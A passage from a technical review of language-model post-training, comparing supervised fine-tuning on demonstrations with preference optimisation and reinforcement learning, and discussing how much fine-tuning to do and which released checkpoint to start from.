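This is strong evidence that preference optimisation adds something to SFT, but the two methods did not have equally good data. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had quickly written for their own posts, whereas the comparisons took trained labellers thousands of hours. The researchers say they could not afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations for a baseline, so some of the gap may come from better data rather than from using comparisons. The main runs also all started from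 SFT models, so they don't show how a pretrained start would have done.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the recipe to general instructions. Labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts in InstructGPT's SFT data, and customers supplied the rest. There were fewer separate instructions than prompts because labellers often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, and the researchers turned it into several prompts by varying the examples in the context.

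Ouyang and colleagues trained two kinds of SFT model on these data. The model that people rated was trained for 16 epochs. The model that started reinforcement learning was trained for only two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, because they found that this helped PPO. They also added pretraining updates during PPO, which reduced the drops in performance on academic benchmarks without much effect on human ratings.

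Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 prompted with examples, the SFT model and finally the PPO models. In direct comparisons, they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time and to the SFT baseline 73% of the time. The last two figures are within the margin of error of each other, which suggests that the prompted and SFT models were closer to each other than either was to InstructGPT. The prompt came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts.

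These ratings compare finished models. They don't show what PPO would have achieved from plain or prompted GPT-3, because the researchers report PPO runs only from SFT models. They also don't measure how much PPO improved its starting model, because the SFT model in the ratings had trained for eight times as many epochs as the one PPO started from.

The researchers varied the SFT start a little. They trained for one or two epochs on the demonstrations, mixing in 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text, and had people rate the models after PPO. The 10% mixture stood out, but they concluded that the final quality was not very sensitive to these choices. If that holds more widely, a team can start preference optimisation from a rough SFT model without losing much quality. The researchers did not test a start without SFT, though.

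For the largest model, the SFT stage took about a twelfth as much computation as PPO and about 0.1% as much as pretraining. The main expense of starting from a fine-tuned model is therefore likely to be the demonstrations.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Zhou and colleagues made the best-known case for a small dataset. To make their model, LIMA, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without preference optimisation. Crowdworkers judged LIMA's answers to 300 prompts equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

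The researchers explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. On this view, a few examples are enough if their prompts are varied and their answers are good. In tests on a smaller model, with ChatGPT as the judge, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Two thousand Stack Exchange examples also worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions.

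InstructGPT's researchers had already found that the type of data can matter more than the amount. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks. The FLAN model won 30% of human comparisons against the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%. Most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas, while the academic collections mainly contain tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification.

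LIMA's thousand training examples left gaps, however. Only 13 of them dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. The model could hold a conversation without training on any dialogues, but adding 30 to the training set made it much better at this. A behaviour that users seldom ask for may need its own demonstrations, or preference comparisons later.

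Meta used far more data for Llama 2, but it too used only a small fraction of the millions of examples available. It found that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for a good result, and stopped at 27,540. When researchers checked 180 examples by hand, they were surprised to find that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones. More demonstrations of the same quality would have taught the model little, so Meta shifted its effort to comparisons and collected more than 1.4 million.

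To keep the reward model accurate, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from its latest chat models. A fixed set of demonstrations can't adapt to changes in the model like this.

LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and Llama 2's 27,540 don't establish the minimum a starting model needs. LIMA was not trained further, so its results don't show how well preference optimisation would have worked from it. Llama 2 did go through preference optimisation, but the report's account of the SFT stage doesn't compare final models that started from smaller and larger SFT datasets. A starting model might need fewer demonstrations than a finished one, since it only has to produce good answers often enough for later training to reinforce them.

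Later work suggests that a small number of demonstrations works better for teaching style than for teaching reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers even though many of them were wrong. The mathematics-trained model was far more accurate. The better starting model therefore depends on whether answers are judged on overall quality or only on the final result. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied. This fits with the far larger SFT stages of Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1, which included many reasoning examples.

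### Where imitation falls short

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of training behavioural cloning and have long known its weaknesses. The most obvious is that the model copies its demonstrators' level of skill. Even Stiennon and colleagues' largest SFT model lost more often than it won against the summaries it was trained on. A model can still exceed its demonstrators, because always picking the most likely next token can avoid some of the lapses of individual writers. On news articles, an SFT model sampled at low temperature did better than the human-written summaries, although it copied heavily from the source.

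Preference optimisation can raise this ceiling if the SFT model sometimes produces better answers than people could write, because people can often recognise such answers.

Errors can also build up, as they can after context distillation, because the model continues its own text when it writes an answer. Suppose it has a 1% chance at each token of choosing one that no demonstrator would choose. It would avoid such errors 68% of the time in a 38-token answer, but less than 1% of the time in a 500-token answer. Each error also makes further errors more likely.

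This problem may be less serious for language models than for the robots and vehicles in older work on behavioural cloning. A pretrained model has seen a huge variety of text, so it may be able to continue sensibly after an odd sentence. Online preference optimisation also addresses the problem directly, because the model trains on its own answers and gets a lower reward when they go wrong. DPO on a fixed dataset of other models' answers does much less to correct it.

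Demonstrations may also contain facts that the model hasn't learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that cloning such answers teaches a model to state facts whether or not it has learned them. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model may instead learn to claim ignorance. The right answer depends on what each model has learned, so no fixed set of demonstrations can suit every model. The SFT loss makes the problem worse because it has the largest gradients on tokens to which the model gives low probability, usually including names and dates it hasn't learned.

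Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using factual questions with checkable answers. They varied how many of the training examples contained facts new to the pretrained model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the others. As it learned them, it became more likely to wrongly answer questions it could answer correctly before fine-tuning. Stopping training early avoided much of this increase in errors. The study supports Schulman's concern for short factual questions, but it does not measure how often SFT causes models to make up facts in long, open-ended answers.

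Reinforcement learning could correct the habit of guessing if the reward for a wrong answer were lower than the reward for "I don't know". For example, a correct answer might earn 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −3. Guessing would then have a positive expected reward only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. Human comparisons provide this incentive only if labellers notice the errors. A labeller who can't check a claim may well prefer a confident, made-up answer to "I don't know".

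InstructGPT's results are encouraging but don't settle whether preference optimisation repairs the damage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, automatic scoring found 25% of plain GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 75% for the PPO model without pretraining updates. All three models had 175 billion parameters. But a model that avoids common misconceptions may still make up obscure facts it can't recall. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had been through both SFT and preference optimisation, so SFT may account for much of that improvement.

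Demonstrations also narrow a model's style, partly by design. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because early experiments showed that a consistent format helped. Preference optimisation can then shift only what still varies among the model's answers, such as length, which it changed in the summarisation experiments. Meta tried to increase this variety by sampling the two answers in each comparison from different model variants and at varying temperatures. Preference optimisation is less likely to repair this narrowing on its own than the other problems with cloning, and it may reduce variety further.

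### Demonstrations from a stronger model

Developers now often have a stronger model write the demonstrations, which costs less than hiring people and can produce better demonstrations. It can also change how much the preference stage seems to achieve. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open projects used GPT-3.5 to write their demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 to judge their comparisons. An improvement after the preference stage might then come only from GPT-4 being better than GPT-3.5.

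They tested this on several families of pretrained models, using prompts from the ShareGPT dataset. In the full pipeline, they trained each model with SFT on answers to 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on comparisons of answers to the other 90%. In the alternative, they used only SFT, on answers to all the prompts. The critic was also the final judge, comparing each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. This should have favoured preference optimisation, which trains directly on that judge's preferences.

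When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, feedback from GPT-4 usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT alone. But SFT alone on GPT-4's demonstrations matched or beat that combination. Adding GPT-4's feedback to a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's demonstrations brought little or no further gain, and the same was true when Claude provided both the demonstrations and the feedback. Most of the apparent benefit of the preference stage had come from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the demonstrations.

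The way the researchers built the comparisons may have contributed. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, because this worked better than two answers from the SFT model. If GPT-4 wrote the teacher's answer and also judged the pair, it probably preferred its own answer most of the time. Training on that preference would largely repeat what SFT on the same answer teaches.

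Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the sampling limit. They simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, ranked by true reward. The teacher's answers centred on about the 80th percentile and the student's on about the 40th. Preference optimisation on the student's own answers improved the student, but the comparisons contained almost no answers as good as the teacher's, so imitating the teacher still worked better. The simulation also suggests that the preference stage should help when the student already produces some answers above the teacher's usual level, because comparisons can pick out those answers while imitation keeps copying the teacher's average.

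The choice of pretrained model mattered more than which model generated the answers in the comparison data. Training two 7-billion-parameter models on each other's comparison data lowered Mistral's win rate only from 71.1% to 68.5% and raised Llama's from 45.0% to 47.6%. Both models had already been through SFT, so this doesn't show that a pretrained model without SFT could be trained equally well on another model's comparisons.

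All these results rest on models' judgements, and the researchers warn against applying them to human feedback. GPT-4 can write an answer as easily as it can judge one. People may not have the time or knowledge to write a detailed answer to every question but can recognise a good one, so their comparisons can contain information that their demonstrations lack. A team that plans to use a model as its judge should first try SFT on that model's answers and use the result as the baseline for preference optimisation.

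## How much supervised fine-tuning to do before preference optimisation

Developers who fine-tune on demonstrations have to decide when to stop. They can vary the number of demonstrations, the number of passes over them and the loss, and they usually save several checkpoints, any of which could become the starting model. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the checkpoint with the best score led to a worse final model than a lower-scoring one. Nearly all of these experiments used checkable rewards. For human preferences, the main evidence is still from InstructGPT, where small changes to the SFT stage made little difference to people's ratings after PPO.

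### How fine-tuning narrows what a model samples

Standard SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, so each further pass over the data lowers the probability of other correct solutions as well as wrong ones. If the training set contains many different solutions to a problem, the model minimises its loss by spreading probability over all of them, so varied demonstrations should slow this decline in diversity.

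Accuracy on a single attempt can rise while this happens. Suppose an early checkpoint solves each of 100 problems 20% of the time, and a later one solves 30 of them 95% of the time and each of the other 70 only once in 1,000 attempts.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@32 | Groups of eight with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 99.9% | 83% |
| Late | 29% | 32% | 11% |

The late checkpoint has the better pass@1, but GRPO learns only from groups in which the rewards differ, and the late checkpoint would produce far fewer of those.

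Real models show a milder version of this. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *PriFT* for one epoch on 100,000 worked solutions and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 21.0% to 23.5%, but the model lost variety before any reinforcement learning, with the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts falling from 64.1% to 55.5%.

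The same training lowered both figures for Qwen3-8B-Base, from 29.9% to 23.2% and from 66.4% to 55.0%. Because average accuracy also fell, narrowing cannot be the whole explanation. The worked solutions may have suited this model less well than its own way of solving problems. Some of the evidence against SFT may therefore be due to the particular demonstrations used.

A weak model has less variety to lose from SFT. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), SFT substantially raised pass@32 on school mathematics for a one-billion-parameter model that was only partly through pretraining and solved few problems without help.

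Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off when they compared standard SFT with GIFT, their softer version. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly higher pass@1 with standard SFT, but the GIFT model gained more from extra attempts. After GRPO, GIFT led with both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model averaged 39.1% on six checkable benchmarks with GIFT and 34.1% with standard SFT.

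### When the best checkpoint gives a worse final model

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of picking a checkpoint by its score. It compared 19 models fine-tuned on logic puzzles with different losses and settings. The demonstrations were about 100,000 correct solutions sampled from Qwen3-8B. Every model then had the same GRPO training, with rewards from rule-based checkers.

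The ranking of the fine-tuned models changed considerably after GRPO. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that scored best before GRPO had been fine-tuned with a loss that trains only on tokens the model already gives a fairly high probability. After GRPO, it scored worst, behind even the model from standard SFT.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two other measures that might predict the final result: pass@k with a large k, and the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers, which they take from *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025). Neither preserved the ranking reliably. They also cite that paper's finding that repeated or very uniform data can raise scores after SFT but leave less room for reinforcement learning to improve them.

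Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. In one of Zhang and colleagues' later puzzle experiments, all the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which is consistent with a test of 80 puzzles. On a test that small, a score near 50% has a standard error of more than five points. Noise is a less likely explanation for a fall from first to last than for a swap between neighbouring ranks.

Similar losses had similar problems in other experiments. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives it, so tokens the model already expects count most. In *PriFT*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base with four losses and then trained each model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives percentages over the five mathematics benchmarks.

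| Loss used in SFT | Average accuracy, before RL | Average accuracy, after RL | Solved within 16 attempts, before RL | Solved within 16 attempts, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

DFT was 13 points ahead of standard SFT in average accuracy before reinforcement learning but three points behind after it. Standard SFT produced an inaccurate model that reinforcement learning could still improve substantially. The DFT model improved little.

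Wang and colleagues blame a feedback loop in DFT. A token that already has a high probability gets a large weight, so training raises its probability, which increases its weight. When they tracked this on medical questions, the probabilities of the initially most likely tokens approached one and those of the lowest-ranked tokens approached zero. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained with DFT on mathematics also had almost no uncertainty about a large share of its tokens.

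PriFT avoids the loop by taking the token weights from a frozen copy of the model, saved before SFT. PriFT-prob uses the frozen model's probability for each token as the weight. PriFT-mass keeps a token if its probability, plus that of every other token that is no more likely, is at least 50% under the frozen model, and drops it otherwise. If the frozen model gives three candidates 45%, 35% and 20%, PriFT-mass keeps the first two, because 35% and 20% add up to 55%, and drops the third. The frozen model processes the training data only once, which adds about 17% to the computation of a two-epoch run.

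### PEAR, a loss designed for the next stage

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to a mismatch between the two stages. In SFT, the model learns from a teacher's text, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own. Suppose the teacher usually follows step A with steps B and C, but the model would almost never do so. SFT makes A more likely, but when the model later writes A itself, it continues with something else, which may not lead to a correct answer.

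Their method, PEAR, reduces the weight of A in such cases. The weight of the token at position t in a demonstration of T tokens is

w(t) = γ^(T−t) × [product over all later tokens of student(token)/teacher(token)],

where γ is a discount of 0.999. The calculation has three steps.

1. For every token in the demonstration, the developers take the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's. They limit the result to between −0.08 and 0.3.
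2. For each token, they add up these values over everything that comes after it, include the discount, and convert the total back into a weight.
3. They multiply the ordinary SFT loss on the token by this weight, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient.

Suppose 50 tokens follow A. If the student assigns each of them a much lower probability than the teacher does, each contributes −0.08, and A gets a weight of about 0.017. If the student does this for only ten of them and assigns the rest the same probabilities as the teacher, the weight is 0.43. Without the limits, a single later token to which the student assigns a thousandth of the teacher's probability would cut the weight of every earlier token by a factor of 1,000. The last token always has a weight of 1, because nothing follows it.

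PEAR depends on the demonstrations being correct solutions. Suppose each whole answer were weighted by exactly the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. Training on the teacher's correct solutions would then have the same average effect as training on the student's own correct solutions, which is what basic reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward does. If the data also included the teacher's wrong answers, the average update would be zero, because training would reward everything the student writes equally. PEAR's usual weights apply to single tokens and have limits, so the match is only approximate, but PEAR seems to make some of the changes that reinforcement learning would make, using stored text. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that PEAR changed the model's parameters more than other losses did during SFT, and that GRPO then changed them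 less.

To test whether the benefit carried over to different problems, they fine-tuned on one collection of puzzles and ran GRPO on another, Enigmata. The table gives the percentage of held-out Enigmata puzzles solved after GRPO. "Direct" means no SFT.

| Pretrained model | Direct | Standard SFT | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
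| Qwen3 8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Both kinds of SFT were far better than none on these puzzles, although direct training did well on mathematics. The puzzles are probably much less common in pretraining data than mathematics problems.

On five mathematics benchmarks, PEAR raised average accuracy after GRPO by four to six points for three models and by 25 points for a fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a larger mismatch between this model and the teacher. The model's baseline, standard SFT followed by GRPO, was also very poor, averaging 1% on AIME 2024. Standard SFT may have damaged the model's existing reasoning ability, in which case much of the 25-point gain comes from avoiding that damage.

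To be useful, each token's weight has to depend on the ratios of the tokens after it. When the researchers used the token's own ratio instead, average mathematics accuracy fell below that of standard SFT for three of four models. The best way to group tokens is less clear. In one comparison on the original puzzles, giving every token in a block of eight the same weight led to 68.8% accuracy, compared with 45.0% for separate token weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend blocks, although most of their results come from separate token weights.

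PEAR also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers don't have if the teacher is a closed model. They can use another model's probabilities instead. For text written by Qwen3-8B, using Qwen3-32B's probabilities worked about as well on pass@1 as using Qwen3-8B's own. Text written by people comes with no such probabilities, and a language model's would be a much less certain substitute.

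### A case where the best start stayed ahead

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that a stronger SFT model generally remains stronger after reinforcement learning. Its method, RPSFT, is meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. Any weight matrix can be split into simple components ordered by size, and earlier work had linked forgetting to changes in the largest ones. RPSFT adds a penalty for changes within the 768 largest components of each matrix and leaves the rest free to adapt. It took 6% more GPU time than standard SFT.

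The researchers fine-tuned three models on mathematics and then ran DAPO on problems with checkable answers. They also tested DFT and a loss that weights demonstrations by importance. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, before and after DAPO.

| Loss used in SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 25.7 → 27.0 | 37.8 → 43.2 | 25.7 → 27.7 |
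| Importance-weighted SFT | 25.8 → 26.4 | 38.5 → 42.5 | 26.6 → 28.4 |
| DFT | 19.7 → 22.1 | 35.8 → 37.3 | 25.9 → 26.0 |
| RPSFT | 26.0 → 27.4 | 39.2 → 45.6 | 26.9 → 29.0 |

RPSFT ranked first on every model, both before and after DAPO, but the order of the other methods changed on every model. On the first two models, importance-weighted SFT was ahead of standard SFT before DAPO and behind it afterwards. On the third, DFT also went from ahead of standard SFT to behind it. Many of the gaps are under a point, so these changes in order are weak evidence by themselves.

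All three models were instruction-tuned versions that could already answer questions, so the SFT stage added a second round of fine-tuning to their developers' own. This probably left less room for gains or losses than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which mostly started from pretrained models and included some extreme losses.

RPSFT also kept more of the models' other abilities. After DAPO, it had the best average on six non-mathematics benchmarks for all three models, beating the next best loss by 0.8 to 1.4 points. A team training a general assistant might value this more than a small gain in mathematics.

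### What could reconcile the results

A simple calculation shows how a better start can lose its lead. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt have rewards that follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. If optimisation moves the model K nats from its starting point in the most efficient way, the average reward rises to

m + s × √(2K).

Suppose a careful starting model has m = 1 and s = 0.5, so its answers are good on average but similar. A more varied one has m = 0 and s = 1.

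| KL from the starting model | Careful start | Varied start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 nats | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 nats | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 nats | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The average score is a good guide to which model to start from if optimisation will be light, but variety matters more as optimisation gets heavier. Real rewards have limits and don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the formula becomes unreliable at large distances from the starting model. It also assumes that training finds the best model at each distance, which sampling may prevent.

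This account fits the results for Qwen3-8B-Base fairly well. Before reinforcement learning, the gap between average accuracy and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts was 32 points for standard SFT, 27 for PriFT-prob, 26 for PriFT-mass and 21 for DFT. The gains in average accuracy from reinforcement learning followed the same order, at 19.5, 9.6, 8.4 and 3.3 points. PriFT-mass still finished first because it had started 16 points ahead of standard SFT. The gap therefore shows how much a model might improve, but a developer also needs to know the model's starting accuracy.

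RPSFT and PriFT seem to have kept their lead because they raised average accuracy while losing less variety than DFT did. The two papers contain five comparisons of four losses, including one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In all five, the loss with the best average accuracy before reinforcement learning also had the best afterwards. Average accuracy never predicted the full final order of the four losses, though in one comparison it failed by only 0.03 points. The share of problems solved within several attempts predicted the final order of average accuracy in three of the five. This share looks like the better of two imperfect measures, but Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it alone.

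Losses that use the model's current probabilities to favour what it already expects have the worst record. One such loss came last on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles. DFT gained little from reinforcement learning in the *PriFT* experiments and finished last on all three models in the RPSFT experiments. Zhao and colleagues also report severe degradation with DFT. PEAR uses the current model's probabilities too, but its weights depend on later tokens and have strict limits. PEAR and PriFT have not been compared directly, so it is unclear whether PEAR would also work better with weights from a frozen model.

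Findings conflict more on whether SFT should keep a model close to its original state. PriFT and RPSFT are both designed to limit unnecessary change. However, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to SFT kept the model closer to the pretrained one without improving the result after GRPO. PEAR also worked better while changing the weights more. A general penalty may block useful changes along with harmful ones. RPSFT restricts only some directions, which could explain why it helped where the KL penalty did not.

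### Full fine-tuning compared with none

Bansal and colleagues tested whether to do SFT at all. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint they ran reinforcement learning directly, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct, which has about 23 solutions for each mathematics problem, and SFT normally used one of them. The reward was based on whether the final answer was correct, with a small extra reward for format.

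On GSM8K's school maths problems, reinforcement learning without SFT raised both pass@1 and pass@32. With SFT first, pass@32 rose steeply during SFT and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning, while pass@1 kept rising, a pattern called sharpening. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions in SFT, so reinforcement learning mostly refined them, whereas without SFT the model had to find its own solutions. Using different questions in the two stages would test this explanation.

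After about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning led to roughly the same pass@1 and pass@32 with or without SFT first. The model without SFT improved more during reinforcement learning because it started from a lower level. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can be unnecessary on GSM8K, but not that it lowers final performance.

SFT helped on harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct training did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning at every stage of pretraining. Using a larger pretrained model, with four billion parameters, did not close the gap, but adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining narrowed it considerably. The need for SFT therefore depended on what the model had already learned in pretraining, which also fits the poor results of direct training on Enigmata.

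When Bansal and colleagues made the demonstrations more varied by using all 23 or so solutions per problem, SFT alone had higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct training or SFT followed by reinforcement learning. SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the best pass@1. A team that can collect several solutions per problem may therefore be able to fine-tune for longer without losing as much variety in the model's outputs, though the experiment varied the number of solutions, not the length of training.

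SFT also lowered average scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by four to eight points, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training on demonstrations and on the model's own scored answers at the same time. At each step, one optimiser computes a weight update from a batch of demonstrations, another computes one from the scored answers, and the average of the two is applied to the model. Of the methods that used one solution per problem, this had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint tested, and it preserved the other abilities about as well as direct training. But its pass@1 was lower than that of direct training or SFT. It would suit a system that generates many answers and can check them, but not an assistant that gives each user a single reply.

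The results come from small models, and those from the earliest checkpoints depend on the random seed. Direct training after 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, but some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve. The published figures for those checkpoints use the runs that improved.

### How long to train in practice

Few of these experiments vary the amount of SFT. The main mathematics experiments in Zhang et al. and PriFT use one pass over about 100,000 examples, while those in Zhao et al. use six passes over 10,000. These papers mostly compare loss functions. Bansal and colleagues trained every model until it stopped improving, so their experiments compare full SFT with none and provide little evidence about lighter SFT.

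Zeng and colleagues ran the clearest test of SFT length on problems with checkable answers. In their experiments on Mistral Small 24B, a longer SFT stage lowered performance after reinforcement learning. This supports stopping SFT early when the demonstrations are short worked solutions like theirs, but it doesn't show that a longer stage on better solutions would have the same effect.

In published recipes, R1 used thousands of demonstrations before its long training run on checkable problems. R1 and Tülu 3 used hundreds of thousands or more before their lighter preference stages. These amounts fit the calculation above, in which variety matters most before heavy optimisation and average quality before light optimisation. But the developers also had other reasons to use large datasets, such as covering writing, safety and general questions, so the recipes don't prove that these amounts are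 best.

None of the five papers behind the comparisons of losses and training orders optimises for human preferences or a learned reward model. The closest test is Zhang and colleagues' experiment on following instructions, which uses automatic checks for requirements such as a word limit. These checks don't measure the quality of the advice in an answer. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, PEAR raised the score on IF-Eval after GRPO from 37.3% to 57.7%. Zhang and colleagues leave learned reward models to future work.

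SFT may do less harm before training on human preferences, for two reasons. First, developers usually limit how far such training moves the model, so the training can make less use of rare answers and the average quality of the starting model matters more. Second, some of the apparent variety in the sampled answers may be misleading. If their scores differ widely because the reward model misjudges some of them, optimisation will favour its mistakes.

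For an assistant, a moderate amount of SFT on varied, good answers is therefore probably safer, even if the model loses some rare ones. InstructGPT's short SFT stage is a reasonable precedent. For a long training run on checkable problems that the pretrained model sometimes solves, the evidence favours much less SFT, or a loss that preserves alternative answers. If the pretrained model almost never solves them, as with the Enigmata puzzles, skipping SFT will probably hurt performance far more than the preserved variety helps.

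## Which released checkpoint to build on and what it passes on

Most teams download their starting model instead of pretraining one, and they can choose from three kinds of release. A pretrained model has been trained only to predict text. A mid-trained model has also had a late stage of pretraining on selected data, such as mathematics or code. A chat model has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and, usually, preference optimisation. The evidence for choosing among pretrained and mid-trained models comes almost entirely from tasks with checkable answers, while the evidence for chat models comes mostly from model judges used in place of people.

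### What can be known about a release

Developers who publish a pretrained model's weights seldom publish its training data. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why Qwen and Llama models respond so differently to reinforcement learning. They suspected a difference in pretraining but didn't have enough detail to check, so they experimented on the Llama weights instead.

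They also found no agreed definition of mid-training, which they describe as a stage that needs less data and computation than pretraining but more than fine-tuning. Developers use it to add a language or subject, lengthen the context window or prepare a model for later training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that leading coding models are now mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, but that technical reports rarely explain how developers built the data or what each choice achieved.

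Mid-training can also include something very close to SFT. A tenth of the mid-training data that Singhal and colleagues used at NVIDIA consists of recorded sessions of AI agents using software tools. The sessions are in the chat template, and the loss covers only the model's turns. A model released as "base" after such a stage has already been trained to imitate an assistant, so its success without further SFT is weak evidence about pretrained models in general.

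The training history of chat models is usually the hardest to trace. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) started from the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and could not tell whether these had been trained with SFT alone or also with preference optimisation. Tülu 3 is an exception because its developers published its training data.

### Two pretrained models under the same training

In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two pretrained models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on such problems with 250 steps of PPO and a checkable reward. Both started with low accuracy. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers began to get much longer and more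 accurate. Its final accuracy was about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama.

The researchers used another model to search the answers for four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failing approach, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generally showed them more often than the small one, but it still seldom abandoned a failing approach, so choosing the larger Llama model would not have fully supplied that habit.

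To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before reinforcement learning. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original result when the solutions included backtracking. It stayed at 30% to 35% when placeholder text of the same length replaced the reasoning, so longer answers alone did not help. Llama did as well with solutions that showed the habits but all reached wrong answers as it did with correct ones. Demonstrations can apparently prepare a model for reinforcement learning without being correct, provided that the later training checks whether the model's answers are right.

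Habits learned from one game might not transfer to other problems, so the researchers also tried more general data. They selected mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, and a control set with almost none. They used Qwen2.5 32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama matched Qwen if it had been trained on the first set, but improved little if it had been trained on the control set.

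The same model rewrote both sets, so its writing style cannot explain the gap. But pages with a lot of checking and backtracking probably differ from the others in more ways, such as the difficulty of their problems. The study also covers only one game and two small models. In Zeng and colleagues' direct runs on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B roughly doubled its accuracy without this preparation, so lacking these habits seems to limit improvement rather than prevent it.

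### Mid-training before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Under GRPO, Qwen2.5 3B wrote steadily longer solutions and scored much higher. Llama 3.2 3B tended to give a boxed final answer first and then repeat itself up to the 4,096-token limit, and its scores barely rose.

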